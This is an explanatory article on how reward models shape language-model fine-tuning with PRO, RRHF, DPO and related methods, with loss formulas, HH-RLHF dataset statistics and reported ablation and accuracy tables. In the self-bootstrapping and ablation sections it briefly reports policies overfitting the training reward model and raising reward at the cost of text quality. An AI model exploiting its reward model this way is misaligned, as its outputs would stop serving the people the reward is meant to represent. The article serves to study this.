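# Does a better reward model produce a better-aligned language model in PRO and similar fine-tuning methods, and how can this be tested?

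## Reward models and fine-tuning on ranked answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Pre-training on a huge body of text teaches a language model to continue text, but not necessarily to answer questions well or refuse to help with a crime. A later stage of training, which researchers call alignment, shifts the model towards answers that people want. People can't grade every answer during this stage, so a reward model does it.

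*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed PRO, a method that ranks several answers to the same prompt from best to worst and trains the language model to give higher-ranked answers higher probability. A reward model often supplies the ranking. It would be surprising if a better reward model never produced a better-aligned language model, but the size and cause of the effect are hard to determine because "better" can mean several things and a ranking passes through a number of steps before it changes what the language model writes. This literature also defines "aligned" narrowly, counting one model as better aligned than another if people, or some stand-in for people, prefer its answers, usually for being helpful and harmless.

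### From preference pairs to a reward model

The basic training data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer someone preferred. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example in which a user wants a girlfriend to cook more often. The preferred answer suggests telling her how much the user enjoys and appreciates her cooking. The rejected answer asks whether the user has considered "making an effort to create more harmonious interactions". Neither answer is terrible, and a different reader could have hesitated between them. Researchers collect such comparisons because they are often easier to get than expertly written answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

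To turn pairs into scores, the field relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend on the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 73%. Multiplying the original scores by ten keeps the answers in the same order, but it raises the difference to 10 and the predicted preference for A to above 99.99%.

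*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a simple model of human choice. The model assumes that each answer has a fixed worth, that a person perceives this worth with some random error, and that the person picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve. Under this model, people disagree only because of random errors in how they perceive the same worth. This is a strong assumption, since two people may want different things.

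*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes how to build a reward model on this basis. Take a language model that has already had some fine-tuning. Remove its last layer, which produces the probabilities of the next word, and have the network output one number instead. Then feed it a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and adjust its weights to reduce the loss

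$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the person's choice. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the scores is nearly three times as large.

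OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Adding a constant to every score does not change the loss, so the team also had to set a zero point, which they did by making the average score of answers written by the labellers zero.

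A trained reward model can score answers that no person has compared. *SuperHF* (2023) gives this as the reason to train one, since it extends the preference signal to a broader range of text than the labelled pairs cover. This is also the main risk, because the model's score for an unfamiliar kind of answer is an extrapolation.

### Three routes from preferences to the policy

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. All the methods below raise the probability of some answers relative to others, but they differ in how and when they use a reward model.

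Reinforcement learning uses the scores live. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Then the policy writes new answers and the loop continues. The standard algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

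where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there partly because the reward model is only reliable near the kind of text it learned from.

PPO uses the numerical value of the score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early assistants this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but wrote that there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, except that earlier work had done so. Some newer algorithms rescale the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Zeng and colleagues describe alongside PPO, standardises each answer's score against a group of answers to the same prompt.

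In alignment based on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the reward model first scores a set of candidate answers, and ordinary supervised training follows on the result. In the simplest version, best-of-n fine-tuning, the policy trains only on the highest-scoring candidate. Dong and colleagues' RAFT repeats this process in rounds. Each round samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy, keeps the top-scored one, and fine-tunes on it, and the next round starts from the improved policy.

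Best-of-n fine-tuning throws away everything except the winner. RRHF, short for "Rank Responses to align Human Feedback", also uses the losers. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collect candidates from any available source, including the policy itself, other language models and human writers. For each candidate $i$ they compute $p_i$, the average log-probability per token under the policy, and add up a penalty over all pairs in which candidate $i$ has the lower reward:

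$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

If the better answer has an average log-probability of −1.2 and the worse one −0.9, the policy ranks them in the wrong order, and the penalty is the difference, 0.3. Once the better answer has the higher log-probability, the penalty for that pair is zero. A second term trains the policy on the top-scored answer by ordinary supervised learning.

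The RRHF loss depends on how the reward model orders the answers, not on whether it scores two of them 0.1 or 5 points apart. Two reward models that order the answers identically therefore lead to the same RRHF training, even if their scores differ. PRO trains on a full ranking too, but its loss can also use the sizes of the score gaps.

By Yuan and colleagues' count, PPO keeps four models in memory during training (the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the expected score), while RRHF needs only one or two. But with a fixed set of candidate answers, a reward model can only reorder them or select among them, so even a perfect one cannot supply a good answer if the set has none.

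Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised objective above, which has an exact mathematical solution. In that solution the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, and the reward model's loss turns into a loss on the policy:

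$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The score $s(y)$ depends only on the policy and the reference model, so the formula contains no separate reward model. In the basic recipe, people decide which answer is $y_w$, but a reward model can also do this. When Song and colleagues added machine-written answers to their data, they used a reward model to rank the enlarged sets, and they trained their DPO baseline on those sets too. A reward model's mistakes can therefore affect a method through the labels, even if its loss contains no reward model.

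### The HH-RLHF dataset

The experiments on PRO, RRHF and RAFT all used preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected (HH stands for "helpful and harmless", RLHF for "reinforcement learning from human feedback"). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies and picked one.

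Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke harmful replies ("red-teaming") and chose the more harmful of the two. The training labels reverse this harmlessness choice, so the preferred answer is the safer one, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes.

Song and colleagues count about 161,000 training pairs, in four subsets:

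| Subset | Task | Where the answers came from | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-base | Red-teaming | Anthropic's initial assistant model | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Helpful-base | Requests for help | The same initial model | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpful-rejection | Requests for help | Samples (usually 16 per reply) filtered by an early reward model | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpful-online | Requests for help | Models trained with reinforcement learning, updated about once a week | 22,007 | 1,137 |

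So a reward model had already shaped part of the dataset before anyone used the data to train another one.

The HH-RLHF labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and did not filter them by the quality of their choices. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled a sample of the pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two goals also conflict, since a flat refusal is a safe reply to a red-teamer but doesn't help somebody who wants help with an essay. A reward model for HH-RLHF has to combine both qualities in a single score, and Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for one did much worse than chance on the other.

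### The question and three claims inside it

The idea that a small reward model might limit PRO's performance comes from an appendix to Song and colleagues' paper. They had tried a variant called self-bootstrapping, in which the policy writes an extra candidate for each prompt during training and the reward model scores it and places it in the ranking. The outcome was mixed, and they suggested that the weak results might come from training a policy of 7 billion parameters with a reward model of only 1.4 billion. They said a larger model size might bring bigger gains and left this to future work. This brief remark concerned only self-bootstrapping and did not specify whether the reward model, the policy or both should be larger.

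In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) criticized researchers for designing new alignment algorithms while using off-the-shelf reward models without checking them. Among other experiments, they trained language models with PRO, using either a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters or one with 34 billion.

Readers of such a comparison can easily confuse three claims. The weakest is that the choice of reward model matters, meaning that replacing one reward model with another while keeping everything else fixed makes the policy better or worse. Almost any difference between the two reward models could cause this, such as their training data, a bias towards long answers, or how widely their scores spread.

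A more specific claim is that raising a reward model's accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score, improves the policy. Testing this requires reward models that differ in accuracy and as little else as possible. Liu and colleagues partly did this in their PPO experiments by using four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each, so that differences in capacity would not confound the comparison.

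The third claim is that the reward model's size matters. A larger reward model might help because it is more accurate, or for some other reason, or it might not help. Larger reward models are not always more accurate. For RAFT, Dong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model with a validation accuracy of about 75%, compared with 68% for a 6-billion-parameter model.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a growing consensus that accuracy on pairs is not enough, and that a reward model must also stay stable when a policy optimises against it and be informative in downstream use. If that is right, a more accurate reward model could still be worse for training, and a larger one could be worth using even if it is no more accurate.

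## How reward scores act inside PRO

In ordinary PRO, the reward model scores every candidate answer to a prompt before training begins. It affects the policy only through the order of the candidates and the gaps between their scores, so a better reward model can help only by changing the order or the gaps. The effect of either change depends on the details of the loss.

### From one pair to a full ranking

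Song and colleagues begin with the Bradley-Terry loss for training a reward model and put the policy in the reward model's place. The policy then needs a score for each answer, and they use the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{|y^k|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^k|} \log P(y^k_t \mid x, y^k_{<t})$$

Here $y^k$ is the candidate in position $k$ of the ranking and $|y^k|$ is its number of tokens. RRHF uses the same quantity. A score of −1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 30%, and −1.0 to about 37%. Averaging over tokens keeps length from deciding the comparison. For example, a 10-token answer that scores −1.2 has a total log-probability of −12, while a 100-token answer that scores −1.0 has a total of −100. Comparing totals would put the short answer far ahead, mostly because it is short.

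With two candidates, the loss is the negative logarithm of $e^{s_1} / (e^{s_1} + e^{s_2})$. With $n$ candidates, the denominator grows to include all of them, so the best candidate competes against all the rest at once. This contrast ignores the order of the others. PRO therefore drops the best candidate, sets the next one against those below it, and continues until only one is left:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{s_i}}$$

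Suppose the policy gives three candidates scores of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.5, from best to worst. The top candidate gets a share of 0.41 against the other two, and the middle one gets 0.57 against the last. The loss is −log(0.41 × 0.57), or about 1.44. Although the policy ranks all three correctly, its loss is not far below the 1.79 it would have if it scored them equally, because the scores are averages and lie close together.

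This product of shares is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices from a shrinking set. Song and colleagues noticed the match after deriving the loss. They also point out that a ranking of five responses needs four of these contrasts, while splitting it into pairs gives ten.

The full PRO loss adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the top candidate, to keep the policy's text fluent:

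$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \beta = 0.05\,(l-1)^2$$

where $l$ is the ranking length, the number of candidates for each prompt. The weight $\beta$ is 0.05 for two candidates, 0.2 for three, 0.45 for four and 0.8 for five. The number of contrasts grows only in proportion to $l - 1$, so the top candidate counts for relatively more in longer rankings. Song and colleagues give no derivation for this schedule. One consequence is that an experiment that lengthens the ranking also changes the balance between the two parts of the loss.

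### Score gaps as temperatures

So far the loss treats every lower-ranked candidate as equally wrong. Song and colleagues considered this unreasonable when the reward model scores two answers almost the same. They wanted a light penalty on an answer that is slightly worse and a heavy one on an answer that is much worse, so they divided each policy score by a "temperature" that depends on the reward scores $r$:

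$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{\exp(s_k / T_k^k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} \exp(s_i / T_k^i)}, \qquad T_k^{i} = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i} \;\; (i > k), \qquad T_k^k = \min_{i>k} T_k^i$$

Dividing by one over the gap is the same as multiplying by the gap, so each lower candidate's score is multiplied by the score gap between it and candidate $k$. Candidate $k$'s own score is multiplied by the largest of those gaps.

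The reward model influences the policy in three ways. It picks the top-ranked candidate, which is both the winner of the largest contrast and the only target of the SFT loss. It orders the remaining candidates, which determines the later contrasts. It also sets the gaps between their scores, which determine how strongly each contrast affects the policy. Reward model accuracy, as Liu and colleagues measure it, depends only on the order.

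### The effect of scale at ranking length 2

With only two candidates, as in the plain HH-RLHF data, there is one gap, $D = r_1 - r_2$, and both temperatures equal $1/D$. The ranking loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{D s_1}}{e^{D s_1} + e^{D s_2}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-D(s_1 - s_2)}\big)$$

PRO's loss resembles the DPO loss, but DPO applies the same constant $\beta$ to every pair of responses, while PRO uses the reward model to set a separate multiplier for each pair. PRO also has no reference model.

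The gradient of the loss with respect to $s_1 - s_2$ has size $D / (1 + e^{D(s_1 - s_2)})$. For example, a policy that has the order wrong might give the better answer a score of $s_1 = -1.2$ and the worse one $s_2 = -1.0$. If the reward model's gap $D$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.74 and the gradient has size 0.26. If $D$ is 5, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient has size 3.66, about 14 times as large.

A larger reward gap can produce a smaller gradient. Once the policy scores the better answer a full point above the worse one, the gradient is 0.19 for a reward gap of 0.5 and only 0.03 for a gap of 5. A pair in the wrong order gets 1.4 times the gradient of a pair the policy has already separated by a point when both reward gaps are 0.5, and about 109 times when both are 5. Adam and similar optimisers rescale gradients, so they would cancel much of a uniform increase, but they would not cancel this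 change in the relative weight of pairs.

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten doesn't change its accuracy, but it does change how PRO trains the policy. Two reward models that differ in size or training data will usually also differ in the spread of their scores, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of spread with the effect of any difference in accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.5 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, and a gap of 5 predicts 99%. A wider spread could therefore reflect either justified confidence or overconfidence, and PRO's loss treats the two alike.

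### When the reward model disagrees with the human label

A reward model with 70% accuracy on the human-labelled HH-RLHF pairs would score the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one in the other 30%, and the gap $D$ would usually be negative in those pairs.

In this case, the loss depends on the product of $D$ and $s_1 - s_2$. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of both factors, so the product doesn't change. If the training code applies the formula as written, the ranking loss on a pair is therefore the same whichever answer the human worker chose. When $s_1 - s_2$ is negative, training pushes the human-preferred answer down. The human label then affects only the SFT loss, which still trains on whichever answer is listed first.

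A programmer could handle negative gaps in other ways. Taking the absolute value of $D$ would keep the human order and let the reward model set only how strongly training favors the preferred response. Setting negative gaps to zero would remove those pairs from the ranking loss. Re-sorting each pair by reward score would let the reward model choose the SFT target as well. These choices would change what an experiment with two reward models measures. With absolute values, for instance, a reward model could contradict half the human labels without reversing any pair.

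Song and colleagues do not say which of these their code does, and it is unclear whether they re-sorted the length-2 data. They write that the training reward model rearranged "all candidate rankings" during pre-processing, which would include the length-2 pairs. But they explain that this was done because the expanded rankings needed sorting, and they describe the length-2 set as unmodified. They also call training on the top answer "SFT" for the length-2 set and "BoN" (best of n) for the longer sets. By their definition, the name BoN applies when a reward model has sorted the answers, which suggests that the length-2 pairs kept their human order.

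In later work from the same group, *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave the same temperature formulas but stated that they scored all their own responses with the training reward model and then re-ranked them. Neither paper explains how the code treats a negative gap, so the papers do not establish what happened to contradicted labels in the original length-2 experiments. Anyone who repeats those experiments should inspect the code first. Longer rankings avoid this problem because sorting by reward score makes every gap zero or positive.

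### Three candidates, with and without temperatures

Rankings of more than two candidates have an effect that pairs do not. Suppose the reward model scores three candidates 2.0, 1.5 and −3.0, with the first two nearly tied and the third far behind, and the policy has them in the wrong order. The last two columns below, calculated from the formulas above, show in which direction and how strongly the ranking loss pushes each policy score.

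| Candidate | Reward score | Policy's score | Push without temperatures | Push with temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.2 | +0.70 | +4.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.0 | +0.11 | +1.26 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −1.1 | −0.81 | −1.79 |

Without temperatures, the three pushes add up to zero. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the policy can reduce it by making all three answers less likely, provided the worse ones fall faster. With temperatures, the pushes add up to +4.45, and most of this goes to the top candidate. Candidate 1's score is multiplied by 5 and candidate 2's by only 0.5, so an equal fall in all three log-probabilities lowers candidate 1's scaled score more than candidate 2's and raises the loss. In rankings of three or more with unequal gaps, the temperatures therefore help keep the best answer likely, as the SFT loss does. They cannot do this in rankings of two,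 because both scores have the same multiplier.

### What happened when parts of the loss were missing

Song and colleagues removed parts of the loss and retrained their 7-billion-parameter policy, LLaMA-7B, on three training sets. One contained only the HH-RLHF pairs. The other two added a third answer to each prompt, from Alpaca-7B (a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions) in one set and from ChatGPT in the other. They scored the results with a second reward model that was not used in training, and passed its scores through a sigmoid function to limit extreme values. They also computed BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Each cell gives the reward, followed by BLEU in brackets.

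| Loss | Pairs only | Pairs plus an Alpaca answer | Pairs plus a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.35 (21.54) | 58.72 (22.11) | 67.97 (23.07) |
| No temperatures | 55.04 (21.41) | 58.40 (21.34) | 68.40 (22.98) |
| No SFT loss | 53.25 (9.85) | 59.71 (18.29) | 67.84 (21.84) |
| Neither temperatures nor SFT loss | 46.17 (5.14) | 32.33 (2.05) | 43.16 (6.25) |
| Only the top candidate's contrast | – | 58.11 (21.10) | 67.75 (22.80) |
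| SFT loss alone | 48.83 (21.80) | 57.66 (23.70) | 63.83 (22.45) |

Removing only the temperatures hardly changed the reward, which fell by about 0.3 on two training sets and rose by 0.4 on the third. Differences this small could easily be noise, and Song and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. Results in their 2024 paper indicate how large the noise might be. When they trained LLaMA-7B with PRO on rankings of three, the reward went from 54.74 with 1,500 prompts to 53.00 with 2,000 and 56.05 with 3,000, although each larger set contained the smaller one. They had the resources for only one run per setting with this policy.

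Removing both the temperatures and the SFT loss was far worse than removing either one alone. With the Alpaca answers, the reward fell from 58.72 to 32.33 and BLEU fell almost to zero. Song and colleagues say the temperatures stop the policy from over-penalising answers nearly as good as the best one, and the SFT loss has a similar effect because it gives the best answer more weight. The arithmetic above suggests a further reason, which is that without either part, nothing in the loss stops the probabilities of all the candidates from falling together. This would also explain why removing only the SFT loss cut BLEU by more than half at length 2, where the temperatures cannot support the best answer, but by much less at length 3. The training sets differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

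The SFT loss may also hide the effect of the reward gaps. In the 2024 paper, it is a sum over the tokens of the top answer, whereas the ranking loss uses averages. If the code follows these formulas, then with two ranked answers the SFT loss pushes on each token's log-probability with a strength of 0.05. For a 100-token answer, the ranking loss in the earlier example pushes with a strength of 0.0026 when the gap is 0.5 and 0.037 when it is 5. This 14-fold difference would matter less for the preferred answer because the SFT loss also pushes on it, but would remain in full for the rejected answer, which gets no SFT push.

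These ablations compared the gaps of a single reward model with no gaps. Song and colleagues do not report how widely that model's scores spread, and they did not test a reward model with a wider or narrower spread. If the length-2 pairs kept their human order and the code used negative gaps as written, removing the temperatures would also have restored the human order on every contradicted pair. That row of the table may therefore reflect both changes.

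The order of the candidates below the top one also had little effect. Training only on the contrast between the top candidate and the others lowered results by 0.6 points with the Alpaca answers and 0.2 with the ChatGPT answers. But with three candidates, there is only one pair to order below the top, and leaving out a contrast may do less damage than training on a wrong one.

Training on the top candidate alone did worse than full PRO on all three sets, by 6.5 points on the plain pairs, 1.1 with the Alpaca answers and 4.1 with the ChatGPT answers. In later experiments, Song and colleagues used rankings of up to four answers, adding some from Alpaca and from Curie, an older OpenAI model, and trained policies of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters on various numbers of prompts. With four candidates, PRO beat SFT on the top candidate in nine of twelve settings, but by only 0.3 points on average. In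 those experiments, most of the reward model's contribution seems to have come from picking the best answer.

Higher reward did not always come with better text. When Song and colleagues removed the SFT loss on the plain pairs, the reward on red-teaming prompts rose from 62.96 to 67.20, while BLEU fell from 12.05 to 6.94. BLEU is a crude measure, since a good answer can share few words with the reference. But the results fit the reason they give for including the SFT loss, which is to keep the policy from raising its reward at the expense of text quality.

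### Letting the policy add its own candidates

In the self-bootstrapping variant, the reward model keeps scoring answers during training. Song and colleagues split the data into parts. The policy adds one answer to each ranking in a part and trains on that part with PRO. The updated policy then generates the new answers for the next part.

According to a footnote in the PRO paper, the naive version of self-bootstrapping, in which the policy adds its own answers to the candidates, made the policy "easily overfit" the training reward model. An answer that the reward model overrates can rank first and become the SFT target, which makes similar answers more likely in the next part of training. A fixed set of candidates limits this danger because the policy can't add answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

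They made two changes to prevent this. They kept the policy's own answer from taking first place from the original top candidate, and they rearranged the reward scores so that they still descended along the ranking. Suppose the original answers score 2.0 and 1.0 and the new one scores 3.0. The new answer has to stay in second place, so the gap between the top answer's score and its own would be negative. Sorting the scores in descending order apparently gives the top answer 3.0 and the new answer 2.0. The scores used for the gaps in this variant are therefore not always the ones the reward model gave those answers.

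Even with these changes the results were mixed:

| Training set | Reward, PRO | Reward, self-bootstrapping | BLEU, PRO | BLEU, self-bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 55.35 | 54.20 | 21.54 | 23.77 |
| Pairs plus an Alpaca answer | 58.72 | 57.44 | 22.11 | 20.68 |
| Pairs plus a ChatGPT answer | 67.97 | 68.36 | 23.07 | 22.96 |

The reward rose on only one of the three sets, by 0.4 points. Song and colleagues speculated that the variant works only when the policy is strong, and they noted that another answer from ChatGPT might have helped more. The overfitting gives some support to their suggestion that the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was too small, since a reward model with fewer exploitable mistakes would be safer to use in a loop. But they had barred the policy's answers from first place, so a better reward model could have improved only the order of the lower candidates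 and the gaps between scores. They would have had to lift that restriction to benefit from the reward model's choice of the best answer.

### Which routes other methods use

Best-of-n fine-tuning uses reward scores only to choose the top candidate. RRHF also uses the order of the other candidates, but not the gaps between scores, because Yuan and colleagues considered comparisons easier to learn than absolute reward values. They also left out a margin, used in earlier work on summarisation, that requires a wider separation between candidates further apart in the ranking. They got good results without it, and tuning it took time. RRHF weights its SFT loss and ranking loss equally. In early trials, multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 made the results worse.

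Many developers who use DPO sample several answers from the policy, score them with a reward model, and keep the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest as rejected. The basic DPO loss then ignores the order of the answers in between and the size of the gap between the top and bottom scores. *GroupDPO* (2026) criticises the use of a single pair because it discards information about the relative quality of the other answers. Listwise methods keep the whole set. The main version of LiPO, which researchers at Google proposed in 2024, also uses the order and the gaps, giving each pair of candidates a weight that depends on the difference between their labels and on their places in the list.

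## How reward model accuracy is measured

Liu and colleagues calculated a reward model's accuracy, the share of labelled answer pairs that it orders correctly, as a percentage:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 50%, and a tie counts as an error.

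### What the count leaves out

Suppose two reward models score the same four pairs. The table gives the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +3 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +4 |
| 4 | −6 | −0.1 |

Both models have an accuracy of 75%, but model A gives nearly equal scores to the two answers in each of the three pairs it ranks correctly, and it ranks the fourth pair wrongly by a wide margin. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is 1.98, compared with 0.23 for model B. If PRO sorted these answers by reward score, model A's mistake would get a multiplier of 6 and each of its correct pairs a multiplier of 0.1. With model B, the mistake would get the smallest multiplier.

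Accuracy also treats all pairs alike when there are more than two answers. In *Starling-RM-34B*, the model card for the larger reward model in the PRO experiment, Zhu, Frick and colleagues average accuracy over every possible pair. If the right order is A, B, C, the rankings B, A, C and A, C, B each get two of the three pairs right. But only the first puts the wrong answer on top, and PRO's SFT loss would train on that answer.

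A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the kind of answers in the test. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 80 reward models on a new benchmark, RewardBench. Starling-34B scored 96.9% on ordinary chat pairs, many of which pair a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, but 57.2% on a harder set, which includes polished answers to a slightly different question from the one asked. They also found that the distribution of raw scores varied widely between reward models. This variation affects PRO's temperatures but not accuracy.

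### How GPT-4 relabelled HH-RLHF

Liu and colleagues considered the HH-RLHF labels too noisy for testing reward models, so they made a cleaned version called CHH-RLHF. They showed GPT-4 each prompt with its two answers and asked four times which was better, giving helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight. They kept the human worker's label if GPT-4 agreed with it at least three times, and reversed it if GPT-4 chose the other answer at least three times. They removed pairs with a two-two split as "vague", along with pairs that had identical answers, an empty answer or toxic content.

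The shares below follow from their counts.

| Set | Original pairs | Removed as toxic | Removed for other reasons | Kept | Kept pairs with reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 76,256 | 634 | 2,970 | 72,652 | 29% |
| Harmless-base test | 2,307 | 903 | 120 | 1,284 | 38% |
| Helpful-base test | 2,341 | 18 | 78 | 2,245 | 24% |
| Helpful-online test | 1,134 | 6 | 65 | 1,063 | 45% |
| Helpful-rejection test | 2,746 | 19 | 136 | 2,591 | 32% |
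| Mixed test | 5,103 | 39 | 213 | 4,851 | 28% |

Accuracy on CHH-RLHF means agreement with GPT-4, so a reward model that reproduced every human choice would score only 62% on the harmlessness test and 55% on the helpful-online test.

The filtering also changed what the harmlessness test measures by removing 39% of the pairs as toxic. The paper defines a toxic pair as one whose preferred answer is toxic, but GPT-4 was prompted to decline to choose only if both answers were toxic or harmful. If the prompt describes the removed pairs more accurately, most of them would have required a reward model to pick the less harmful of two bad replies, which is common in red-teaming.

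Toxic pairs make up only 0.8% of the mixed test set, which supposedly combines all four types of data. A proportional mix would have contained more than 500 toxic pairs instead of 39. The mixed test set and the training set therefore both seem to consist almost entirely of helpfulness questions. Toxic pairs also make up 0.8% of the training set, which contains fewer than half of HH-RLHF's 161,000 training pairs.

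Some of the reversals surely corrected mistakes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF pairs in different random orders and averaged the gaps between their scores for the two responses in each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the response the human had rejected. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the worker preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label a validation set. It agreed with 95.6% of the human labels among the 500 pairs with the largest average gaps in favor of the human label, and with 16.4% among the 500 with the largest gaps against it. The ten models had learned from human labels, so their agreement with GPT-4 is some evidence that many of the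 labels they contradicted were wrong.

Where the average gap was near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 54.4% of the time. In one such pair, the two replies to a request for a running routine are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?", and either choice is reasonable. CHH-RLHF's filter for vague pairs probably misses many cases like this, because it only detects inconsistency in GPT-4's choices, which can be consistent even when people would be divided. The filter removed 3% of the training pairs, whereas four random choices would split two-two 37.5% of the time.

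The order of the answers could also have affected the labels. The prompt template always puts the human-preferred answer first, so a language model biased towards the first answer would confirm too many human labels, and one biased towards the second would reverse too many. Asking four times doesn't cancel either bias, because the order stays the same.

### The accuracy table

Liu and colleagues tested reward models from earlier alignment research on the cleaned test sets. All figures are percentages, rounded to one decimal place.

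| Reward model | Harmless-base | Helpful-base | Helpful-online | Helpful-rejection | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 45.3 | 66.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 53.6 | 58.4 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 57.8 | 60.1 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6 | 71.4 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 72.2 |
| Beaver-7B | 61.8 | 25.4 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 46.3 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5 | 70.0 | 60.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
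| Starling-7B | 75.8 | 79.5 | 64.8 | 69.4 | 78.2 |
| Starling-34B | 77.3 | 80.5 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 |

The PRO experiment used Pythia-1.4B and Starling-34B, which are at nearly opposite ends of this table. Pythia-1.4B is 4 to 9 points better than guessing, and Starling-34B is 24 to 30 points better. Every test set has more than 1,000 pairs, so a gap of 20 points or more cannot be explained by which pairs happened to be selected.

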